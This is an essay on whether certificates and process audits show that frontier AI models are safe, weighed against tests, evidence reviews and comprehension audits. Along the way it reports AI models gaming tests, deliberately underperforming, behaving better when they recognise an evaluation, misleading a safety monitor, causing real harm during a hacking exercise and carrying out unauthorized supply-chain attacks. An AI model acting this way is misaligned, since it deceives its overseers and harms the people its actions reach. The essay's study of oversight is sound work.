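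Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect test results. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* (2025) tested Anthropic and OpenAI models in four scenarios and found that how often the models appeared to cheat depended heavily on the prompt.

A model could also underperform on purpose. METR looked for this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately. The review also detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results might be misleading gave METR further confidence. The approach was sensible, but it relied on the model's reasoning fairly reflecting its behavior and on OpenAI's answers being accurate. Even a test by an independent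 organization can therefore depend partly on information from the developer.

### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. A frontier model could do something similar without being programmed to, because it may detect that an exercise looks artificial. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and never cheats in those, but cheats 5% of the time in unrecognized tests and in real use. Testers would measure a cheating rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in real use.

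A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that thinks nothing is at stake may behave worse. The Claude models that did harm in Anthropic's rebuilt exercise had recognized it as fake, so they might be more careful on a real network. But Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation, so a model that attacks only what it calls fake could still do real harm. Testers don't know whether to adjust the score up or down.

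Simply asking the model is not enough either. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. A model's reasoning can also mislead monitoring software. Anthropic tested new monitors, designed to catch sabotage and reckless behavior, on the records of the incidents. They caught the others but would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

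Testers could reduce the problem by replaying real work, as OpenAI does in some of its reviews before using a model internally, or by making exercises hard to tell from real tasks. But more realism makes mistakes, such as the open connection in the Claude incidents, more dangerous.

### Situations nobody tested

Agents that work well alone may behave very differently in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated.

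The habit also carried over to new work. On a fresh problem with no teammates' submissions to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen any submissions. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Because Vaid controlled what the agents saw, this is good evidence that exposure caused the cheating, at least in these tasks. A company that runs agents in teams would learn very little about this risk from a score for agents working alone.

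A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks may not carry over to other kinds of misbehavior, either. In September, UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Its successor's good score in Gray Swan's tracker is consistent with that result, because the models and the situations were different. A buyer who wants to know about supply-chain attacks needs a test for them. Testers can keep adding situations, but no list of tests covers everything a general-purpose model might do.

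### Capabilities that outgrow the tests

UK AISI's experts spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months, and newer models then outpaced the later projection too. Even at the 4.7-month rate, that length would have more than doubled in the five months it took to build the test. Once a model succeeds every time, the test can't measure how much better the next one is.

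METR has run into the same difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models reached about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026. Measuring this requires people to attempt the tasks too. For the tasks that no one completed, METR had to estimate how long a person would need.

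Two reanalyses show how much the results depend on such estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the speed of improvement barely changed under different assumptions, but that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking a person two minutes are about as hard for AI models as tasks taking 30. A rise from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. Both problems would affect a safety threshold stated in hours.

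The scores may also overstate what models can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that, at 80% reliability, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than those based on OpenAI's internal use of AI and 41 times longer than those based on Google's. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) also reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful.

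This is less reassuring for hacking than for research, because models do best on tasks where they can check their own success automatically, and an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked.

### What a positive and a negative result establish

Good tests can still be far more informative than a certificate. In the earlier example, a customer who thought a model had a 70% chance of being safe could raise her estimate only to 71% after learning that its developer was certified. Suppose testers flag 80% of unsafe models and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones. A clean result would raise her estimate to 92%, and a flag would lower it to about 6%. If weak elicitation led the testers to flag only 20% of unsafe models, a clean result would raise it only to 74%. These percentages are invented, and the real ones surely differ between a test for hacking and a test for deception.

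A positive result is usually stronger evidence than a negative one. After 12 successes in 12 attempts, UK AISI can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on at least 78% of further attempts under the same conditions. Positive results can also mislead, because a setup error can make a task easier than intended, or an agent can look up an answer it was supposed to work out. Testers can check for both by reading the transcripts. A positive result for a disposition shows that the model will misbehave in some situation. That may be enough to hold back a release, but it doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

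A negative result always depends on the conditions of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy show that it couldn't beat that network with the tools and budget it had, but it might succeed with better tools or against an easier target. Negative results can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change, since users keep inventing new tools and methods.

Developers therefore have to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold, and it strengthened the testing of its safeguards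 and security controls to match. If it had waited for proof that the model had reached the threshold, weak elicitation would have favored release.

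## Is a sound process still necessary?

The tests on Astra did not settle what OpenAI should do with the model, because somebody still had to interpret an unclear result. Defenders of process conformity argue that test results always need interpretation, and that a test protects nobody unless a reliable organization runs it, records it honestly and acts on it. On this view, a certificate may be weak evidence about a particular model, but good evidence requires a sound process.

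### What a test score leaves open

Anyone who relies on a test score has to trust the way the tester got it. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites a list of 43 questionable research practices that misrepresent what AI systems can do without amounting to outright misconduct. An easy way to mislead is to run a test several times and publish only the best result. In an earlier example, testers flagged 80% of unsafe models, and a clean result raised a customer's estimate that the model was safe from 70% to 92%. Suppose the developer can repeat the test up to five times and publish the first clean result. If the repeats are independent, the chance that an unsafe model ends up with a clean result is

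$$1-0.8^5\approx0.67$$

Almost every safe model gets one too, so the customer's estimate should rise only to 78%. The published score looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, she would need a complete log of the runs and some reason to believe nobody had edited it.

A score also applies only to the version and settings that the testers used. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor makes a correct finding about one part of a company and draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. Developers keep many versions of a model, including previews for partners, custom builds for single customers and internal research models, and an auditor may examine the best-behaved one. The company may also connect a new tool or relax a filter a week after the test. A test score can therefore be misleading unless somebody keeps track of whether the model in use still matches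 the one that passed.

### Weak servers and future models

Some harms would not show up in any test of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen. A thief who copied a model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work, could run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer could have tested those filters perfectly but left the weights on a poorly guarded server. Internal use creates a similar gap, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

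This is a good reason to examine the whole organization, but not a reason to review its paperwork instead of running tests. Testers can try to break into a company's servers much as they try to get past a model's refusals, and they would learn more from trying to copy the weights than from reading the policy on who may copy them.

A test also covers only an existing model, while customers and regulators have to worry about next year's models too. Suppose a careless developer has a 90% chance of producing a safe model each time, and a careful one has a 99% chance. Both will probably pass an accurate test of their next model. But the chance that all of their next 12 models are safe is only 28% for the careless developer, compared with 89% for the careful one. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows how much a better process improves the odds for frontier models, but any improvement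 would compound with each release.

### When regulators turn to management rules

Food regulators faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests can detect bacteria, but the meat sometimes has to ship before the results arrive. Processing plants also differ too much for one equipment rule to suit them all.

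Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain when governments should regulate how companies manage risk. If companies are alike and their technology is stable, a regulator can prescribe the equipment or method. If it can measure the harm cheaply, it can set a limit and let companies decide how to meet it. If neither is true, it can require each company to look for its own hazards, plan how to control them and keep records. Under the American food rules known as HACCP, for example, a processor identifies the points in production where it can control a hazard, sets a limit for each, and logs whether it stayed within the limit.

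Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the theory to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They think a uniform performance test is reasonable for a narrow product, such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, but much harder to design for a general-purpose model with many uses. They would therefore require developers to keep looking for risks and to document how they handle them, with regulators or outside auditors checking.

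Frontier AI only partly fits the theory. Methods are hard to prescribe because the technology changes very fast, and nobody can measure everything a model might do. But UK AISI can measure whether a model breaks into a particular simulated network, and the theory favors testing for dangers that can be measured this way. Coglianese and Lazer accept combining testing with process rules. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), for example, set limits on Salmonella alongside its HACCP rules, though a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that those limits exceeded its authority.

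They also model when a company will bother to plan. In simplified form, it will look for hazards and then act on what it finds if

$$E(M)-C_p>-P_1\quad\text{and}\quad M>-P_2$$

Here $C_p$ is the cost of planning, and $M$ is the company's gain or loss from carrying out the plan, which it can only estimate beforehand as $E(M)$. $P_1$ is the penalty it expects for not planning, and $P_2$ is the penalty for planning and then not following through.

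Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal an improvement worth $1 million to it. If planning costs $50,000, the company will plan even if no regulator requires it. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a hazard the regulator would force it to fix for $2 million. Before the cost of planning, the expected value falls from a gain of $100,000 to a loss of $100,000, so the company prefers not to plan. The expected penalty for not planning would have to exceed $150,000 to change its mind. A developer that has to delay any model that does badly on a test has a similar reason not to test very hard.

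The expected penalty depends on the size of the fine and the chance that someone detects the violation. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for the large developers its law mainly covers, and the EU's maximum of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. Lawsuits and lost customers may deter developers more than either fine.

Early evidence on HACCP is encouraging about the rules' effects but not about compliance. In 2000 and 2001, the USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44. Of those, 42 had not fully analyzed their hazards. Yet the USDA's samples showed that Salmonella had become 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product, since the rules took effect. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures don't rule out other causes, but if the rules did cause the drop, they worked even in plants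 that a strict auditor would have failed.

Inspectors stationed in the meat plants could see whether staff followed the plan but often lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was sound. Food and Drug Administration inspectors visited fish processors once a year. About half the time, the product line they had chosen was not running, so they only reviewed the paperwork.

Coglianese and Crum cite later studies that found less toxic pollution in states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after HACCP was introduced. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, however, Coglianese and Nash write that such approaches deserve more use but are unlikely to produce results "significant or reliable enough" to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

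### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend process rules on different grounds. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that scientists' uncertainty about how dangerous a model is may justify postponing a ban, but makes it more urgent to require developers to register models, assess risks and report incidents, because governments will otherwise stay ignorant.

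Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from it.

Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who email a supervisor about a possible design flaw, because an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. If the law requires the records and lets courts and regulators see them, a manager knows that any warning she ignores will stay on file, which should give her a reason to act on it. They argue that the burden of their proposed requirements is modest because the largest developers have already promised to meet some of the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments.

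This works only if leaving a danger out of the records is riskier than including it. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a food company gains little by listing a hazard that no inspector would find, especially one expensive to fix. The people who know most about a hidden danger may therefore be best able to keep it hidden. Whistleblower protection, which is on Casper and colleagues' list, would help.

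The recent incidents partly support the argument from records. Outsiders can criticize OpenAI for continuing its hacking tests after the June warning because OpenAI had a record of the warning. But most of what they know comes from OpenAI's own account, and another company could have kept the same records and published nothing.

Casper and colleagues use "process" more broadly than an ISO auditor does. Their 15 proposed goals include risk assessments by independent outsiders, with a report on the methods and findings. Rules like that would produce facts about the model, so a critic of process conformity could support all 15. Their argument gives much less support to an audit that only checks whether a company followed its own policy.

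### Necessary for what?

A careless developer can release a safe model by luck, so the defenders' argument is about knowing that a model is safe. Even that does not always require a sound process at the developer. Gray Swan can count how often an agent cheats without knowing who approved its release. But Gray Swan's own process has to be sound. Its staff have to keep the test items private, record every run and check that the scenarios work as intended.

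Justified confidence requires a reliable process somewhere between the model and the person relying on the result. A laboratory may measure the alcohol in a blood sample precisely, but the measurement is useless in court if the police can't show whose blood it is.

The developer's own process becomes necessary when only the developer can supply the facts. Outsiders can't find out on their own how many unreleased models a company has, what those models did in training, or who can copy the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors should look at governance partly for this reason. Knowing who wrote a document and what pressure that person was under helps auditors judge how far to trust it.

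This is a strong argument for process, but not for certificates. A certificate would have added nothing to the tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, or to its willingness to act on the results. Most of the meat plants that the USDA reviewed did not comply, but their products may still have become safer.

It is also unclear what a certifier of frontier developers should count as sound. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that experts have not reached a stable consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier models, which standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 were not written for. Some of the problems it lists exist because scientists disagree about methods, and others because AI developers' habits conflict with established risk management. An ordinary auditor can help mainly with the rest, where everyone agrees on the right practice but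 companies carry it out badly.

A process can also decay while its certificate remains valid. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies safety engineering methods to the risk of people losing control of AI agents. It finds that laws such as SB 53 and the EU AI Act partly reveal which controls exist, but that regulators do not generally require companies to show whether those controls still work as well as they used to. Useful signs of decay would include exceptions to the rules on what agents may access, and the number of code changes agents write compared with the number people have time to review.

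Suppose a reviewer has eight hours a day to check code written by agents. If they submit 20 changes a day, she can spend 24 minutes on each. If the agents improve and submit 400, she has 72 seconds. The policy still requires a person to approve every change, and the log still shows her approval. An auditor who checked only the policy and the log would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, the auditor would have to calculate how much time she has for each change.

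Defenders can fairly reply that outsiders need some way to learn that a process works, since they can't watch it themselves. This makes the quality of the check more important than the existence of a certificate. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, companies may produce the required plans and analyses only for show.

### What certificates can cost

Critics say weak evidence can do harm because people give it real weight and producing it takes resources. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that a reviewer may wrongly find a company compliant and create "a false sense of security" inside and outside it. A reviewer who also sells the company consulting or model evaluations has a reason to be lenient. Employees may withhold what they know, for example because they doubt that speaking up will change anything.

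Financial auditing gives some evidence that this danger is real. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI would be especially exposed because only a handful of frontier developers could hire them. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, answer to a body that audits them, and state how much confidence each audit supports. These are sensible measures, but the paper concedes that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest after major reforms.

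Another worry is that audits divert effort. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish what organizations do in the name of safety from the actual prevention of injury. They argue that this "safety work" is mainly a performance, which may prevent injuries but also serves other purposes. According to *Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post that criticizes the paper, it describes four types of safety work: affirming that the organization values safety, proving this to outsiders, writing and following rules, and changing the physical conditions of the work. At an AI developer, preparing for an audit would be a way of proving safety to outsiders. Sealing a test environment or repairing a flawed training task would be closest to changing the physical conditions.

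Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, studied safety professionals at work and found that they concentrated on the first three types. It was harder for them to change physical conditions within their organizations. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and line managers' goals took priority over their advice. The study is good evidence of how safety professionals spend their time, but weaker evidence that paperwork displaces useful work, because engineers may have been making the physical changes while safety staff kept the records.

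The injury studies also suggest that certification does not usually make workplaces more dangerous, as it might if paperwork crowded out a lot of prevention. However, paperwork could do more harm at an AI developer, because few people can design a good test of hacking ability, and they cannot design new ones while they prepare documents for an auditor. Defenders can answer that a company could hire other people to prepare the documents, and that a written policy can direct effort as well as use it up, as Karnofsky says Anthropic's did.

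Regulators have noticed the problem too. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a session with Rae and Provan, the Australian regulator Comcare asked what evidence it and others rely on when they regulate management systems to influence frontline work.

Companies also use certificates as marketing, and customers are usually the ones asking for them, as Schellman says. Coglianese and Lazer note that a company may join a voluntary program just for public relations. But a marketing motive doesn't make an audit worthless, and it gives companies a reason to pay for one. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that without credible audits, careless developers can make the same safety claims as careful ones at lower cost. A credential would let customers reward the careful developers.

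A certificate is evidence that a developer is careful only if a careless developer would struggle to get one. A developer can meet ISO/IEC 42001 with risk thresholds it wrote itself, so a careless company with enough money for consultants and record-keeping could probably get certified too.

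## What would an audit have to examine to tell us about the model?

A careless company would find it harder to pass an audit of its evidence than an audit of its paperwork. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) comes close to an audit of evidence. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field was very low. A model that could do research without people might greatly speed up progress in AI, or in fields such as biology where progress can be dangerous. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, including the questions from a staff survey, and the review took about seven weeks.

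### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The company treated AI research, the field it understood best, as an early warning for the others, and concluded that the risk was low in all of them.

The argument depended on the claim about entry-level researchers. Anthropic's autonomy tests were little help, because its models already scored near the top of what most of the tests could measure. The company relied mainly on a survey in which 16 employees were asked whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

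Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met the threshold. But five had initially given higher answers. Three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five directly and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR (2026) found that one of the five never answered the question directly, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

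METR had a more serious objection to the answer options. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic would have gotten the same result, and 40% is not "very low". METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Anthropic titled the survey after ASL-4, its label for a stricter tier of safeguards, and told employees that their answers would help rule that tier in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic also followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

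METR considered the small sample a minor problem, although even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no, up to 17% of the staff could plausibly have disagreed. It was more concerned that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work, as it had learned from its earlier trials with programmers. It also thought that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI progress could still speed up dramatically if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

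Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. A company has no record of public use when it decides whether to release a model, and it never gets one for a model that stays internal.

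A process auditor would have found that Anthropic ran the survey, followed up on surprising answers and disclosed the original ones in the system card. She might have caught the miscount by comparing each reply with the summary. To object to the 50% option, she would have had to ask whether the answers could support the claim. METR also wrote a second version of its review, assuming that Anthropic would correct its description of the missing answer. In that version, METR dropped its complaint about the description but kept its main complaints about the evidence, because correcting the description would not make the survey stronger evidence.

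### What more access revealed

A few weeks earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR had assessed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Again, METR agreed with the conclusion but found parts of the argument weak. Anthropic had listed eight ways such a catastrophe could begin. METR fully agreed that five of them added little risk. It only mostly agreed about the other three, because Anthropic's case for those relied on its alignment tests, and METR suspected that the model could recognize some of the test scenarios as artificial.

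METR could compare the company's account with its own results. It had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although METR's setup had changed between the two tests. It also learned things that were not in the public report. For example, Anthropic told METR that its scan for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic had people check that these tasks looked no worse than the rest, and METR then downgraded its concern from significant to minor.

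The 16-person survey was also part of this argument. In March, METR believed that all five employees had changed their answers. It learned about the missing one only during the later review, after Anthropic shared more records of the follow-up.

Neither review mentions the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, because METR worked mainly from Anthropic's documents and answers. An auditor would have needed to search Anthropic's test transcripts to find it.

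### How much an auditor takes on trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such differences explicit. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What she could still miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries several versions of the model, can turn off its filters, sees a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing gave no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to elicit; undisclosed models; gaps between documents and practice | Now |
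| AAL-2, moderate | Months; sees part of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, and decision records; interviews staff | The company's test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in anything she did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | The auditor saw every major training run, and computing records show no hidden ones | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Perhaps early 2027 |
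| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assume large investments soon. The paper roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

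At AAL-1, an outsider tests the model instead of accepting the company's word about its own test. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, so a developer that ran a test five times and published the best result would struggle to hide the other four. She also confirms that customers are using the version she examined. At AAL-3, the auditor can use computing records to look for models that the company's process leaves out. She can compare the computing power a developer used with the training runs it declared, much as someone could have compared PIP's gel purchases with its sales.

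METR tried to look beyond released products in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk of misaligned behavior by the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally over one month.

However, the levels describe what an auditor can see, not how good her tests are. Even at AAL-3, according to the paper, the best available alignment techniques may have unknown weaknesses. Anthropic had complete access to Mythos 5 and the transcripts of its attack, yet it took about a month to recognize that the model's alignment was part of the problem. An auditor with the same access could know as much as the company, which would be far more than outsiders know today, but the company may itself be wrong about the model.

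### Findings that expire

By the time METR finished reviewing the R&D argument, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the company's February report nor the review covered. METR said so in a footnote. A reader who remembered only that METR had found the risk very low could easily have assumed that the finding applied to Mythos Preview.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every audit finding name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If one of these changed materially, the finding would be downgraded until an auditor rechecked it. Auditors would review slow-changing things, such as governance, once or twice a year. New models and serious incidents would trigger their own reviews, and software would monitor the live product continuously.

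Suppose each update to a product has a 5% chance of invalidating an audit's conclusion. After 20 updates, the chance that the conclusion still holds is

$$0.95^{20}\approx0.36$$

A certificate that lasts three years would look the same after the twentieth update as before the first.

Anthropic's sabotage report already contained a rough version of this idea, a list of claims that would have to stay true for its conclusion to apply to similar future models. METR thought the list should also include the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunity to do harm.

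Expiry dates would deal with models that change between audits, but they would not help if the conclusion was wrong from the start. Nobody has agreed on how large a change should count as material, and a company would have a reason to call its changes small, so expiry dates work best if the auditor can see the changes herself.

### Checking a company against its own framework

Third-party compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a developer has followed its published safety framework, are less demanding. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* distinguishes these from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and how staff apply it are good enough to control the risk. METR's reviews were closer to adequacy reviews, because METR judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions.

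The paper describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of an audit. In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm reads documents such as organization charts and compares them with the framework as written, and the company announces only that a review took place. The public would learn almost nothing from this. In the comprehensive version, accountants work with technical experts who can also interview staff and inspect code and monitoring systems. They turn the framework into a detailed list of controls and check each one. The company publishes a summary every year and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

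A comprehensive review would be good at catching a developer that skipped a test or ignored its own threshold. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to their managers. But like any stricter audit against the same rules, the review would still pass an unsafe model whose developer had followed those rules. A compliance reviewer looking at the 16-person survey would probably have recorded that Anthropic assessed the model's research ability, as its policy required.

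### Asking people what they approved

Records do not show whether the people who signed them understood what they approved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI now writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic has quoted one employee describing days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an oral exam. An auditor with inside access picks a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. In a session of up to about 90 minutes, they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without using AI to produce their answers. At least one person must be able to answer on each important aspect, and the auditor considers whether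 they understood the work when they approved it or only studied it afterward.

If the team fails the audit, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on that work until the team fixes the gap. After repeated failures, the team loses its authority to release anything and must roll back earlier releases. The audit is not supposed to affect anyone's performance review, since people who fear for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

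A fairly small random sample would reveal a widespread problem. If staff don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If the share is 5%, the auditor needs 90 audits for the same chance. A single failure in 17 audits wouldn't show how common the problem is, because the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 29%.

To see whether human attention is declining, Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in open-source AI projects. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Where the researchers detected no use of AI, people still reviewed about 80% of changes, as before. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level, and to 36% for changes made with AI. This fits the earlier example of an overloaded reviewer whose approvals still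 look complete. Fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, and frontier developers may work differently from open-source projects.

ISO/IEC 42001 auditors don't test whether staff understand their work, and a certificate with a broader scope would not change that. According to registry entries that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Anthropic's certificate covers its Claude models and the "AI Research & Development activities" that support them, a wider scope than the company's help pages suggest. OpenAI's certificate covers the development of its models.

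A comprehension audit might have exposed the misunderstanding that led to Anthropic's break-ins if an auditor had asked the people running the hacking tests how they knew the environment was sealed. But it could not have exposed Mythos 5's recklessness, because Bodkin and colleagues deliberately do not expect anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, which nobody in the industry can do. Even a team with a perfect score could therefore be surprised by its model.

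Nobody has tried the idea yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of the company's. They concede that finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits were bad at finding gaps.

### Who lets the auditor in, and who pays

All these designs depend on a company showing outsiders things it would rather keep private. When METR reviewed the two Anthropic reports, Anthropic could veto publication of the reviews but never did. METR only reworded one minor point in the March review, to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. A reader can't tell what METR would have written without the veto.

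The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team's six members have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company cannot veto their analysis, according to the same article. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

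In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning training run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. This comes close to supplying what the earlier reviews lacked, because METR will sample the model at several stages of training and read the records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

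Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges doubts that accounting rules would count such an auditor as independent.

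METR published criticism of the survey, which is some evidence that these ties don't silence it. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion both times, and two reviews are too few to show what it would do if it disagreed. The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot remove them.

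Companies also decide when to invite a review. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. METR later reviewed one section of the report.

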